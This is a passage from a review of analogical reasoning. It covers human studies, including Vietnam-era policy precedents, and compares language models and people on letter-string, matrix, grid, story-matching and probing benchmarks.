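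Experts at work fall somewhere in between. Goldwater et al. (2021) describe studies of microbiologists in their own laboratories, who often used analogies with both a shared principle and surface similarity, and occasionally used distant ones. Neither these studies nor Blanchette and Dunbar's show how often such analogies are sound. Blanchette and Dunbar's participants were arguing for opposite policies, and both sides could draw a well-structured comparison.

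### Precedents for Vietnam

Government officials choose their own precedents, have advisers to challenge them, and face serious consequences if they are wrong. Yuen Foong Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, used declassified records and interviews to study the 1965 decisions that took the United States into a full-scale war in Vietnam. Khong argued that precedents shaped those decisions, because officials used them to define the problem, judge the stakes and predict which policies would work. Some historians thought that officials cited precedents only to justify what they had already decided.

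The most influential analogy was with the Korean War. The United States intervened in 1950 and saved South Korea from a communist invasion, but China entered the war after American troops advanced towards its border. Applied to Vietnam, the analogy implied that intervention was necessary and could succeed, provided it did not provoke China. Khong thought this explained why President Lyndon Johnson rejected both withdrawal and the heavier attacks that some of his military advisers wanted, and chose gradual bombing and a limited build-up of troops.

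George Ball, a senior State Department official, had attacked the comparison in a memorandum in October 1964. He pointed out that in Korea the United States had a clear mandate from the United Nations and a stable government to defend, and the enemy had openly sent an army across a border. South Vietnam had a weak government and a population tired of war. Ball thought France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide, but he failed to persuade Johnson. Khong, drawing on the same psychology as the laboratory work, argues that officials tended to pick precedents by surface similarity and then interpreted new evidence to fit them.

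In *Thinking in Time*, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May (1986) recommended that before using a precedent, officials should write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. Then they should list the likenesses and differences between the two cases. One of their examples is from 1976, when a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a strain of swine flu that experts linked to the pandemic of 1918. The US government began a programme to vaccinate the whole country, and more than 40 million people had the injection, but the pandemic never came. A list of differences could have included that doctors in 1976 had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often follows flu, which doctors in 1918 did not, and that the flu had not spread beyond the base.

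A list makes officials look for differences they might otherwise ignore, but it doesn't show which ones matter. In June 1965 Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, compared the American position in Vietnam with that of France in 1954. He found plenty of differences, many of them in French politics, and concluded that the French precedent should not deter the United States. To judge whether he was right, officials had to ask what had caused France to lose and whether the same cause would operate again. That causal link is the vertical relation that Hesse and Bartha look for. Neustadt and May supported their method with case histories and did not run a trial comparing officials who used it with officials who didn't.

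Another weakness of case histories is that everyone knows how they ended. Ball's memorandum looks wise because the United States lost. If South Vietnam had survived, historians might cite the Korean precedent as a sound one, even though Johnson would have had the same information in 1965. Historians also choose which decisions to examine, and they study disasters and triumphs more than precedents that made little difference.

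The same problem affects stories about business. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* points out that celebrated analogies may be the ones that worked among many that failed. Wayne Huizenga drew on his experience of consolidating another industry to turn local video shops into Blockbuster. The company later treated Netflix's business as equivalent to its own DVD distribution, and faltered. Whether Blockbuster is evidence for or against reasoning by analogy therefore depends on whether the story includes Netflix.

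Such histories also can't provide a figure for precision or recall, because they record the analogies that people chose and discussed, but not how many sound ones never came to mind or how many bad ones people dropped without discussion. Khong's evidence best supports the narrower claim that experienced people can keep relying on a precedent after a colleague has explained in writing what is wrong with it.

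### Strong and weak baselines

People distinguish sound analogies from superficial ones best when they rate a pair they are given, so this task provides the strongest human baseline. They do especially well with short stories about familiar events, and worse when they lack knowledge of the subject. Gentner and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Reed, in which people sometimes rated a mathematics problem with a similar topic as more useful than one with the same structure. They also cite work by Novick, who found that expert mathematicians were quicker than novices to reject misleading problems that they had recalled. Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999) found that people who wrote down reasons for their ratings judged the matches to be sounder and were worse at distinguishing good matches from bad ones. A study that requires its human raters to justify every answer could therefore set the baseline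 too low.

People seldom recall the right source from a different subject, so their recall is a weak baseline for judging models. The rates were 12 per cent for Gentner and colleagues' distant stories and three in 15 for the fortress, which a model can easily beat. The students compared with models in *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* also missed many valid analogies, though they seldom applied a wrong one. People do better after comparing two examples. In *Reviving inert knowledge* (2009), Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues found that such a comparison helped people recall events with the same structure from their own past.

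People also seem poor at resisting a favoured precedent, although most of the evidence comes from cases like Vietnam. In a small laboratory parallel, Gick and Holyoak's first experiment, ten students read a version of the fortress story in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of them then suggested cutting into the patient or inserting a tube, compared with five of the ten students who read no story, even though everyone had been told that surgery was impossible. The researchers had encouraged the students to use the story and counted even ideas that the students later rejected, so the result shows a pull towards the precedent more than a failure to judge it. A useful precedent also crowded out other ideas. In the second experiment, 28 per cent of students with no story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, but only 2 per cent of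 those who had read about the general's divided army did.

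## Do models solve analogy puzzles by following relations?

The letter strings that Hofstadter and Mitchell used to test Copycat have become a common test for language models, along with number grids, coloured grids and word pairs. These puzzles require little more than common knowledge, and most people agree on the answers. However, a model's right answers are hard to interpret. A model that changes ijk to ijl after seeing abc change to abd may have followed the relation, or it may have relied on many similar puzzles in its training text. To find out which, researchers keep the relations the same and change something else.

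### GPT-3 against students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared students at the University of California, Los Angeles, with GPT-3, a model from the company OpenAI. They invented one type of puzzle, the digit matrix, so that GPT-3 could not have seen it before. A simple one looks like this:

```
[2] [3] [4]
[3] [4] [5]
[4] [5] [ ]      answer: 6
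```

Harder matrices combine several rules or build one column out of the digits in the other two. GPT-3 did better than the 40 students on average on every type, though the best student solved every problem. GPT-3's odds of being right were 1.88 times the students' when both had to write the answer, and 6.27 times when both chose from a list. If the students had solved half the problems in each format, GPT-3 would have solved about 65 per cent when writing answers and 86 per cent when choosing them.

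GPT-3 also did better than 57 students on letter strings, where its odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times theirs. Some of these puzzles doubled the letters in the target or reversed their order, and others involved changing "cold cool warm" in the same way that abc changes to abd. The puzzle types that students found hard were mostly hard for GPT-3 too (a correlation of 0.70). Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without being trained to do so. They also reported that it did worse on letter strings when they left out a short introductory prompt or wrote the puzzle as a full sentence.

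### Changing the alphabet

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) repeated the letter-string test with fictional alphabets. In one, b and u trade places, so b follows t. If aucd changes to auce, then qrst should change to qrsb. Other alphabets had up to 20 letters reordered or consisted entirely of symbols.

People solved 75 per cent of the simplest puzzles, averaged over ordinary and fictional alphabets, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-3 and 45 per cent for its successor, GPT-4. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with the fictional ones, especially the symbols. Yet the models could usually name the next or previous letter in a fictional alphabet when asked directly.

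The gap narrowed on harder puzzles because people did badly too. When the target differed from the source in three ways, such as being reversed, doubled and interleaved with irrelevant letters, people got 26 per cent right and GPT-4 got 20 per cent. The comparison also depended on which people were tested. On the simplest puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, Lewis and Mitchell's online participants did better than the students whom GPT-3 had beaten.

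### Is the problem counting?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024), the original team replied to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell and to similar results from Damian Hodel and Jevin West. They argued that a puzzle in a fictional alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, and that language models count badly. One of their examples shows why counting matters:

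```
alphabet, letters 1 to 9:     x y l k w b f z t
alphabet, letters 10 to 18:   n j r q a h v g m

q a h v  →  q a h m       v is 16th and m is 18th, so move two places
k w b f  →  k w b t       f is 7th and t is 9th
```

When GPT-4 could write and run code, it used the code to look up the letters' positions. It then solved 40 of 60 puzzles with steps of one place and 30 of 60 with steps of two, about as well as people did. It did equally well with a second alphabet that the researchers had just made up, so it can't have remembered the answers.

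Forty-six per cent of its errors followed a valid rule that the designers had not intended. For example, xklyw changes to xylkw in the alphabet above. The intended rule puts the letters in that alphabet's order, but swapping the second and fourth letters has the same effect. The intended rule changes hrqaj to jrqah, while the swap gives haqrj, which is marked wrong even though it follows a relation.

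However, Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, whereas the version with code usually reasoned at length first. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from writing out the steps, as reasoning models now do routinely, rather than from using code. The best evidence for the counting explanation is that GPT-4 solved only one of ten puzzles that extended a sequence by two places, and that was the one where it had used code to measure the step in the source.

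Lewis and Mitchell changed digit matrices by moving the blank from the last cell to a random one and, separately, by replacing the digits with symbols. Counting does not obviously explain their results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72 | 77 | 70 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81 | 48 | 79 |
| GPT-4 | 81 | 48 | 79 |

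GPT-4 could say where the blank was in all nine positions of a simple matrix, so it understood the layout. The drop may occur because an answer in the last cell continues the text, as language models learn to do, while an answer in the middle has to fit what comes after it. In a separate test with stories, GPT-4's accuracy also depended on which answer came first.

Replacing the digits with symbols barely lowered the models' performance, which counts against the idea that they merely recognised familiar runs of digits. The comparison is slightly unequal, though, because the symbol version left out problems in which the digits count up or down, which Webb and colleagues had found harder.

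Lewis and Mitchell showed that these models' scores on a standard format poorly predicted their scores on another format with the same relations. Webb and colleagues showed that a model can fail such a variant for reasons unrelated to analogy. Neither team tested reasoning models.

### Children, adults and unfamiliar symbols

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave easier letter-string puzzles to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models. All of them did five puzzles in the Latin alphabet and then puzzles of the same kinds in the Greek alphabet and in an invented list of symbols, which stayed in view.

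```
Latin:     a b → a c      g h → g i
Symbols:   * @ → * %      ~ $ → ~ {

order of the symbols:  * @ % ! ^ # ~ $ { ? = :
```

Children and adults did equally well in all three alphabets, but every model did worse in Greek and worse again with symbols. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
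| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

All four models did better than the children or about as well in the Latin alphabet, but worse with symbols. Llama's trouble identifying which symbol came before or after another partly explains its result with symbols. Claude 3.5 could do this about equally well in all three alphabets, so the same problem doesn't explain its drop from 68 to 46 per cent.

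The models sometimes copied the change literally, answering gc instead of gi because the c in the source had replaced a b. Literal copies made up between 5 and 21 per cent of each model's answers and none of the people's. Stevenson and colleagues also limited each model's answer to ten tokens, or short pieces of text, so their results show how well the models answered without working through a puzzle, whereas the children could take their time.

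### Mapping meaning onto symbols

A letter string has almost no meaning, whereas real analogies require the reasoner to pick out the relevant facts about familiar things. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, wrote puzzles in which the meaning of a word determines a string of symbols:

```
square     =>  C C C          horse    =>  * * * *
rectangle  =>  c c c          ant      =>  ! ! ! ! ! !
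circle     =>  C C            chicken  =>  ! !
oval       =>  ?              human    =>  ?
```

The answer on the left is "c c", since an oval is to a circle as a rectangle is to a square. On the right, the number of symbols matches the number of legs, and mammals get asterisks, so the answer is two asterisks. The solver isn't told that legs and mammals matter. The puzzle on the right therefore comes closer than the others to what Hofstadter's camp thought a test of analogy should require, because the solver has to build the description as well as align it.

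On the shapes puzzle and similar ones, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 405B did not do significantly worse than people, most of whom were Brown University students. But a solver can also get "c c" from the symbols alone, so Musker and colleagues wrote a version that requires the words. On that version, people and Claude 3 scored about 70 per cent, while GPT-4 and Llama scored about 35 per cent.

Two other versions are more relevant to telling sound analogies from superficial ones. When the researchers changed the order of the lines, the models did much worse, but people did not. When they replaced the words with unrelated ones, such as banana, fireplace, bean and plug, people's scores fell by about 15 percentage points from the ordinary version, Claude 3's by about 50 and GPT-4's by about 60. Both models did well when the researchers removed the words altogether, so they could complete the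 pattern but could not ignore the unrelated words.

Only 14 people took the two versions with unrelated words, so the size of the human drop is uncertain. People were also misled when the first three words were related but the last was not, as in square, rectangle, circle and lime. Their scores were about 50 points lower than on the version without words.

On the animal puzzles and others like them, Claude 3 matched people in all four versions. When the symbols depended on two non-numerical properties, GPT-4 beat people by about 70 per cent to 40, but it scored only 20 to 30 per cent when the number of symbols mattered. Musker and colleagues acknowledged that this supports Webb's explanation for some failures. That explanation doesn't account for why unrelated words or a new order of lines matter so much.

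### Word pairs

Lewis and Mitchell left out word-pair analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", because models solve them easily, which probably has to do with how models represent words. A computer can represent each word as a long list of numbers that gives a point in space. The step from "man" to "woman" is then roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". The four points roughly form a parallelogram, so the missing word should lie near B − A + C, where A, B and C are the first three words.

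In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had six models complete 846 word analogies that people had completed in an earlier study. They then asked new participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how similar the two relations in a completed analogy were. The participants rated five models' answers higher than people's, but the largest average difference was only 0.18 points, for GPT-5-mini.

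The models did better than people because they gave fewer weak answers. The most common answer to a problem made up 85 per cent of the models' responses and 64 per cent of people's, and people gave many unusual answers that raters disliked. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model beat people and two did slightly worse. Still, some good answers came only from models. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", raters gave the models' answer "shock" a score of 6.4 and people's best answer, "chaos", 5.6.

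The study gives mixed evidence on whether models follow the relation or just pick a word associated with the third word. The models' lead in ratings was larger where their answers fitted the parallelogram better than people's did, while closeness to the third word was not linked to a larger lead. But closeness to the third word predicted which answers the models gave slightly better than parallelogram fit did, and the parallelogram showed up only weakly in the models' internal representations. So even when a good answer fits the relation, we may not be able to tell from it how the model found the answer.

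### Coloured grids

In François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Scores on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, have risen so fast that failures from 2025 no longer describe current models. In December 2025 ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reported that the best commercial model it had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8 per cent in November 2026, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The winning score in the yearly competition also rose, from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

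In *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) argue that these puzzles mostly test near analogy, because their rules concern colours, positions and counts. In October 2026 they released 200 grid puzzles based on real objects and phenomena such as pulleys, candles, tides and cats. In one, teal cells stand for ice, red for hot water and blue for cold water. Ice melts only where it touches hot water, and the two become cold water that fills as many cells as they did together.

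They tested 80 undergraduates and four models from late 2025. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with exact marking and then with small slips allowed.

| | Exact | Allowing slips |
|---|---|---|
| People, one attempt | 58 | 69 |
| GPT 5.2 | 48 | 51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29 | 43 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 9 |

The gap is larger than it looks, because each model got credit if any of its 12 attempts succeeded. But Chen and colleagues left each model's reasoning effort at its default setting. Claude Opus 4.5 came last with 7 per cent, which probably understates its ability, since it had led the commercial models on ARC-AGI-2 with extended reasoning. All four models predate the latest ARC-AGI scores, so the results can't show whether distant analogies are still harder for the best models.

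A correct grid doesn't prove that the solver saw the analogy. The puzzle based on Kepler's second law (the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times) can be solved just by noticing that the number of purple cells stays the same. The researchers therefore asked solvers what each puzzle resembled. Among people, correct answers to that question correlated only moderately with correct grids (0.39). On the pulley puzzles, Gemini always identified the pulley and got 67 per cent of the grids right, while GPT 5.2 never identified it and got none right.

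Their method for improving these scores, ConceptSIR, borrows Copycat's idea that one concept can slip into another. A model suggests what the grid might represent, then suggests related concepts. The method then writes a program for each concept, runs the programs on the examples and uses the errors to revise both. With Gemini 3 Pro supplying the concepts and GPT 5.2 the code, it solved 9 of 17 puzzles, many of which the models had rarely or never solved. The concepts, the code, the repeated checking and the combination of two models may each have helped.

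Test conditions still affect newer models' scores. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games whose rules the player has to discover, and every leading model scored below 1 per cent when the benchmark launched in March 2026. In September, Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent when it could keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. As with GPT-4 and the fictional alphabets, the lower score was partly a result of the test conditions, not just the model's ability to find the rule.

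### From puzzles to real comparisons

Puzzles make it easy to test whether a model is sensitive to presentation, because a researcher can change the symbols or the order of the lines and know that the relation is still the same. A user can run the same check on a real analogy by rewording the comparison or adding an irrelevant detail, then asking the model again. If its verdict changes, the model was responding to something other than the relation. A consistent verdict can still be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake about the target every time.

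Puzzles seldom test whether the target has the relation the conclusion needs, because the designer has usually made sure it does. One exception is Copycat's best-known problem, in which the solver is told that abc changes to abd and has to decide what xyz should change to. The obvious rule, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, fails because no letter follows z. The solver has to notice this and find another rule, such as replacing x with the letter before it to get wyz. Even here, the only outside knowledge the solver needs is the alphabet.

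Real comparisons depend on facts from outside the puzzle, which can contradict its answer. An answer to ARCANA's melting puzzle gets full marks for keeping the number of cells the same, because the designers deliberately ignored differences in density. Real ice takes up about 9 per cent more space than the water it melts into, so an engineer who applied the puzzle's rule to a tank of ice would overestimate the volume of water after melting.

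## Can models recognise the same structure in texts about different subjects?

Stories are closer to real arguments than letter strings or coloured grids are, because they have characters, settings and topics that can distract a reader from the relations. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model reads a story about a problem at work that ends in a reward, and must decide which of two other stories is analogous to it. One is also about a problem at work but ends in rejection. The other is about a breakup and, after a series of hardships, ends happily with a second anniversary. The breakup story is the right answer, although it shares little with the original except that hardship comes before a good outcome.

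### Stories that share a proverb

The example comes from a test called ARN (Analogical Reasoning on Narratives). Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues (2023) built it from 2,500 short stories that crowdworkers had written to illustrate 250 proverbs, such as "no pain, no gain". Two stories count as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb. Each of the test's 1,096 items contains a story, an analogous story and a distractor that illustrates a different proverb.

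To vary surface similarity separately from the proverb, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list the characters, relationships, actions, goals and locations in each story, and compared the lists with a text-similarity program. They counted a distractor as near if it resembled the original in at least three of these five respects, and far otherwise. For far analogies, they picked the story with the same proverb that the program rated least similar to the original. For near analogies, GPT-3.5 drafted new stories with the same proverb and similar details, and the researchers edited them. They paired every distractor once with a near analogy and once with a far one.

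The table gives the percentage of correct answers when models saw no examples first. Guessing would score 50.

| | Near analogy, far distractor | Near analogy, near distractor | Far analogy, far distractor | Far analogy, near distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6 | 97.2 | 96.8 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4 | 94.0 | 92.5 | 57.1 | 29.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.1 | 81.3 | 50.4 | 21.7 |
| Text-similarity program | 84.3 | 71.5 | 12.6 | 1.0 |

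The human figures come from only two research assistants, who judged 120 of the triples, but the difference is large. GPT-4 nearly matched them on near analogies but got only about 44 per cent of far analogies right. Its 29.1 per cent in the last column is too low to come from guessing, so the distractor's surface similarity must have drawn it towards the wrong story. Distractors in which the characters did similar things misled it most.

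The bottom row gives the scores of a program that always picks the story with the most similar text. It scored 1 per cent in the last column partly because the researchers had used the same kind of program to choose the far analogies. Always picking the less similar story would therefore score almost 100 per cent in that column without any understanding of the stories. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge this but think it unlikely that models used this strategy, because each question was a separate run. However, one smaller model, UnifiedQA-11B, scored 74.6 per cent in the last column and no more than about 61 per cent in any other.

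When shown solved examples before each question, GPT-3.5 and an open model, Llama 2, scored nearly ten percentage points higher on far analogies but lower on near ones. GPT-4's scores changed in the same directions, but by less. When the examples also named each story's proverb before giving the answer, the two GPT models scored up to 30 points higher on far analogies and still slightly lower on near ones.

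Reliance on surface similarity would explain this pattern. A model that picks the story with the most familiar details can get near analogies right without recognising the shared structure. Examples that focus it on the proverb help when those details are misleading, but they also make it rely less on the details when they would lead to the right answer. Sourati and colleagues likewise suggest that the models were already solving near analogies from surface cues.

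GPT-4's explanations usually referred to a message or moral. In some, it correctly described the message of the right story but then chose the wrong one. In others, it gave a message that fitted the story it had chosen but not the original.

Models also had trouble with scientific analogies. According to *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025), Yuan and colleagues found in 2023 that models including GPT-4 often struggled with SCAR, their benchmark of structural analogies. A model may know a famous comparison from its training text, such as the atom and the solar system, and still fail to match the corresponding parts in an unfamiliar one.

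### The same events with different causes

A proverb describes a story very loosely. The stories Gentner and colleagues wrote for their experiments on reminding allow a stricter test, because the wrong option can have the same characters and nearly the same events as the right one. In *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025) gave 18 such problems to models from 2024.

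In one of them, a principal raises his own salary and says there is no money for the teachers. A teacher who had wanted a raise sets fire to his office in revenge. Both options are about a sailor, McGhee, who wants a few days on land:

| | What happens first | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Right option | The captain announces a vacation for himself and keeps everyone else on board | McGhee blows up the captain's cabin in revenge |
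| Wrong option | McGhee grows impatient and tries to blow up the captain's cabin | The captain announces a vacation for himself and keeps everyone else on board for repairs |

Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 85 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 82 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for people. Inani and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, which used an older model, BERT, to turn each story into a list of numbers and picked the option whose numbers were closest to the original's. This method was correct 78 per cent of the time. Most of these problems therefore don't require a model to work out who did what in response to what, so the larger models' scores don't by themselves show that they can follow causes about as well as people can.

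The models and people also found different problems hard. Only the smaller GPT-4o-mini made errors that correlated significantly with people's, and 18 problems are too few to measure such a correlation well. The models particularly struggled with four problems. In one, a mockingbird sings for a squirrel in the hope of getting food, and the squirrel refuses because he sings badly. In both answer options, a man gives his mother a present in the hope of getting a loan, and she refuses. Her reason in the right option is that the present is junk, and in the wrong one it is that he has been wasting his time while she worked. The options differ only in this reason, and this kind of difference decides whether a real analogy holds.

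The stories date from 1993, so the models may have seen them in training. When the models first wrote themselves hints about each problem, their scores rose further, which Inani and colleagues take as a sign that memory doesn't fully explain the results. They also report that when Lewis and Mitchell reworded the correct stories to look less like the originals, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86 to 72 per cent and people's from 78 to 70.

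### Ranking twenty stories

In preliminary tests for *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) found that choosing between two stories had become too easy to be informative. They instead took ARN's stories, removed the badly written ones, and asked models to score 20 candidates from 0 to 10 for how parallel each was to an original story. A candidate counted as parallel if it shared the original's proverb. Some of the parallel stories resembled the original on the surface and some did not, and the same was true of the other candidates.

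Their main measure, mean average precision, rewards a model for putting the parallel stories near the top. Suppose that three of six candidates are parallel, and a model ranks them like this:

```
Rank   Story           Parallel stories so far / rank
1      parallel        1/1 = 1.00
2      not parallel
3      parallel        2/3 = 0.67
4      not parallel
5      not parallel
6      parallel        3/6 = 0.50

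average precision = (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.72
```

A perfect ranking scores 1, and a ranking that puts the three parallel stories last scores 0.38. The mean average precision is the average of these scores over all the original stories. McGovern and colleagues also report how often a model ranked a parallel story above a non-parallel one, which is easier to compare with guessing.

| | Mean average precision | Pairs in the right order |
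|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 89% |
| Llama 1B | 0.35 | 49% |
| Llama 8B | 0.35 | 45% |
| Guessing | | 50% |

The two small Llama models did no better than chance. Khojasteh and colleagues found much the same with two 8B models on the original triples. Without the researchers' own system, which extracts each story's structure before comparing it with others, those models got between 41 and 52 per cent of far analogies right.

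GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 can clearly find a common theme in stories about different subjects. Both date from late 2025, so current models may do better. It is less certain how much they have improved on GPT-4. A ranking score can't be compared directly with a percentage of correct choices, and the 0.82 combines near and far analogies, so it doesn't show how the models would do on ARN's hardest combination. The stories and their proverbs have also been public since 2022, so newer models may have been trained on data that shows which ones belong together.

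### Naming a pattern and matching it

To match two stories by proverb, a model could name the proverb in each and compare the names. *GEB-Bench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested naming and matching separately. It has 25 patterns, or motifs, such as recursion, symmetry, tiling and bottleneck, and each appears in pictures, stories and mathematical statements.

The stories express a motif through the way they are told. A tiling story repeats one sentence template eight times with different people and objects, as a tiled floor repeats a shape. In a bottleneck story, three plot threads cross the same single-log bridge and then separate. A reader who attends only to a story's subject may therefore miss its motif.

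GPT-5.5 named the motif in a picture correctly 88.1 per cent of the time when it chose from a list of four, and 77.6 per cent of the time when it chose from all 25. When it had to choose which of four stories shared the picture's motif, it was right 71.9 per cent of the time. It was right more often, 82.4 per cent of the time, when it matched the same pictures to mathematical statements, which often name the relation or express it in symbols.

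A model might choose the wrong story because it has misread one of the stories. To check this, the researchers had four models name the motif in the picture and in each of the four stories, one at a time. They then looked only at questions where a model had named all five correctly. They also replaced the model's final choice with a simple rule that picked the story with the same label as the picture. The table gives the percentage of correct matches in this follow-up.

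| | All questions | Questions with all five labels right | All questions, matched by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 84.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.1 | 71.7 | 89.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0 | 43.2 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.7 | 41.6 | 66.2 |

GPT-5.5 chose the wrong story about a quarter of the time even when it got every label right. In one case, Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly labelled a picture of cubbyholes and the story with the repeated sentence as tiling, and another story, in which two speakers take turns, as alternation. But when asked to match the picture to a story, it chose the one with the two speakers.

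Part of this gap may come from how the matching question was posed. The models had a list of motifs with descriptions when they named motifs, but not when they matched a picture to a story. Without the list, a model could reasonably have matched them by subject or mood, or by a different pattern they shared. Telling the models the picture's motif raised GPT-5.5's score to 87.1 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash's to 96.2 per cent. The models may have been able to make the intended comparison all along, but needed clearer instructions about which one to make.

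The answer key is also open to dispute. The researchers had GPT-6 Astra review the items without seeing the intended labels. It chose only the intended motif for just 39 per cent of the pictures, and accepted several motifs for another 45 per cent. A picture of a camera, for example, could show self-reference, recursion or nesting. On the 82 questions where GPT-6 Astra agreed with the picture's intended label, GPT-5.5 got 65 right by choosing directly and 80 by the rule, so unclear pictures don't explain the whole gap. In only 31 questions did the picture and all four stories pass the review. GPT-5.5 got 26 of those right directly and 30 by the rule.

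Larger models in the Qwen3-VL family were steadily better at naming motifs but not at matching them. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of stories they labelled correctly rose from 24 to 64 per cent, while their scores for matching pictures to stories were 28.6, 39.5, 35.2 and 39.5 per cent (guessing would give 25). A model that describes the structure of two cases well may therefore not compare them as well.

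### Looking inside the models

A model that gives a wrong answer may have missed the relation, or it may have found it and failed to use it. Researchers can investigate which happened by examining the numbers the model computes as it reads. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers, called a representation, for every piece of text. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from those numbers, such as whether two stories are analogous.

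Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, trained probes on Qwen2.5-14B. They gave the model an original story paired with either an analogous story or a distractor that shared many of the original's nouns. In the middle layers (20 to 30), the probes told the two kinds of pair apart 82.9 per cent of the time on average. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model develops a representation of analogical structure.

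Another possible explanation is that a probe separated the analogous stories from the distractors by detecting shared words, since the distractors shared nouns with the original and the analogous stories shared few. The probe could have learned to pick the less similar story, a rule that would also succeed on ARN's hardest items.

A second measurement is harder to explain this way. The researchers compared the representations of individual tokens in two stories and counted the pairs that were each other's closest match.

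```
alignment score = mutual closest matches / number of tokens in the shorter text
```

In one pair of stories, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When the model chose the right story, the original story aligned better with the analogous story than with the distractor, even though the distractor shared more words with the original. When the model chose wrongly, the distractor aligned better in most layers. The model's choices correlated with the alignment of parts, which fits structure-mapping theory well. This doesn't prove that the alignment caused the choices, because the researchers measured the alignment without changing it.

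Lee and colleagues did intervene in a simpler task, with word pairs such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to". They kept only analogies where the model knew both facts and couldn't guess the answer from "*1984*" alone. When the model was wrong, its representations still held information about the book and the author but often lacked the relation between them. The researchers then tried two repairs:

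1. They replaced the first pair in the prompt with one that had worked before, such as another book and its author. This corrected between 32.3 and 38.4 per cent of the errors, depending on the model.
2. For the errors that remained, they copied the model's representation of the second word, here "Jane Austen", into the position of the word "as". This corrected between 25.9 and 38.1 per cent of them.

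The second repair suggests that a model can extract a relation and still fail to apply it to the next pair. People tend to have trouble noticing a relation but usually apply it easily once they do, as with the fortress and the tumour. The percentages are closer to an upper limit than to a typical result, because the researchers reported the best of many combinations of layers they tried and used only three kinds of relation. They did not repair any wrong answers about stories.

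McGovern and colleagues claim in their title that models know more than they say. They tested this on Augustine's Latin sermons, where phrases with a parallel form often follow one another, such as "satiety might thirst" and "strength might be weakened". The task was to rank phrases by how parallel they were to a given phrase. A probe on the smallest Llama model reached a mean average precision of 0.93, but the same model reached only 0.18 when asked to do the ranking itself.

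However, a method that ignored the words and ranked phrases only by how close they were in the sermon scored 0.98, and adding the model's representations made almost no difference. The model had read the whole sermon before the researchers extracted those representations, so the probe may have been picking up each phrase's position. The prompted model couldn't use position because the researchers had shuffled the candidates. The gap between 0.93 and 0.18 is therefore weak evidence that the model understood the parallels but couldn't express them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also got shuffled candidates and scored about 0.90, so the task can be done from the wording.

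On the proverb stories, probes on the small Llama models reached 0.35, the same as prompting. McGovern and colleagues found no hidden knowledge of story structure in these models that a better prompt could bring out. Lee and colleagues got a more favourable result, but they used a larger model and an easier task with two kinds of pair.

### Pickles and cactuses

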